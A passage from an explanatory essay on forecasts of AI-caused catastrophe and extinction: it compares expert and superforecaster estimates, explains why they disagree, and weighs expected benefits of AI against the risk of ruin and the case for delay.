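|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures do not show that experts have become calmer since 2022, because tournament participants gave one overall estimate, while the panel, a different group of people, gave two conditional ones. The new survey also compares AI with all causes together instead of with nuclear war. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

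These answers can be used to estimate roughly the risk from sources other than AI. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for 10%, which leaves about 5%. With slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7% and the remainder is also about 5%. Medians from different questions need not add up, and some panelists thought AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe. Still, the experts do not seem to expect rapid progress to remove much of the risk from other sources. If that risk is only 5%, AI could remove at most five percentage points by 2100, half of what the median expert expects it to add.

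In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Yet the median expert also saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. These answers are consistent because AI can improve most people's lives and still cause some terrible accidents. The experts also expected losses from everyday crime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress.

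### Why the forecasters disagree

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, the estimates were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous and whether people would have time to respond.

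Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and AI has never caused a global catastrophe, while AI experts reason more from what the systems may be able to do. People who think a danger is serious are also more likely to study it, so experts on AI risk are not a random sample. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* makes a similar point about its respondents, who were attending a summit on existential security.

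By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four tests, and the experts 24.6%. This counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI improves. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and people who predicted the short term well were no more or less worried about the long term than the others. The results therefore don't show which group's estimate of catastrophe is better.

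The wording of a question can also change the answer. Members of the public gave very different estimates when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. According to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also had to revise its report on the panel's first results because one question had asked what panelists would later conclude rather than what would happen.

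The forecasters disagree widely, which a median does not show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ran from less than one in a million to 37%. Almost any benefit from AI would be worth the risk at the low end of that range, but hardly any would be worth it at the high end.

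### Average gains and the risk of ruin

Some people reject this kind of accounting because average gains cannot make up for ruin. Suppose a gambler stakes all his money on every round of a game, with a 99% chance of doubling it and a 1% chance of losing it. His average winnings grow enormously, but after 100 rounds there is a 63% chance that he has lost everything and cannot win it back. In the same way, the lives AI saves in hospitals would not compensate anyone if it later killed everybody.

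Jones acknowledges that his models treat the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the chance that everyone dies is worse, since if only 10% died, the survivors could rebuild and have children. If they are right, the acceptable risks in his table are too high.

The reply is that a world without AI would still face nuclear weapons and pandemics. At 0.2% a year, its chance of a global catastrophe within a century is 18%. This is a good answer for global catastrophe but a weaker one for extinction, because a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would probably leave survivors, and forecasters think AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to leave none. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could reasonably prefer a larger risk of catastrophe to a smaller risk of extinction.

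How much extra weight extinction deserves is also disputed. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that common estimates of the value of preventing it are much too high, partly because they ignore the risks that would remain. If humanity is likely to die out from another cause within a few centuries, saving it from AI secures only those centuries, not millions of years. This weakens the objection from ruin but does not remove it, since everyone alive today would still die.

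The reply also assumes that the only choice is between having AI now and never having it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. In the invented example, a ten-year delay would mean ten more years at a risk of 0.2% a year. If developers used the time to halve the early risk of AI, the chance of getting through the century would rise from 86% to about 90%. If they made nothing safer, it would fall to 85%. To make up for the delay, they would have to cut the early risk from 1% a year to about 0.85%. That is a modest target, though the calculation leaves out the patients AI could have saved during the delay.
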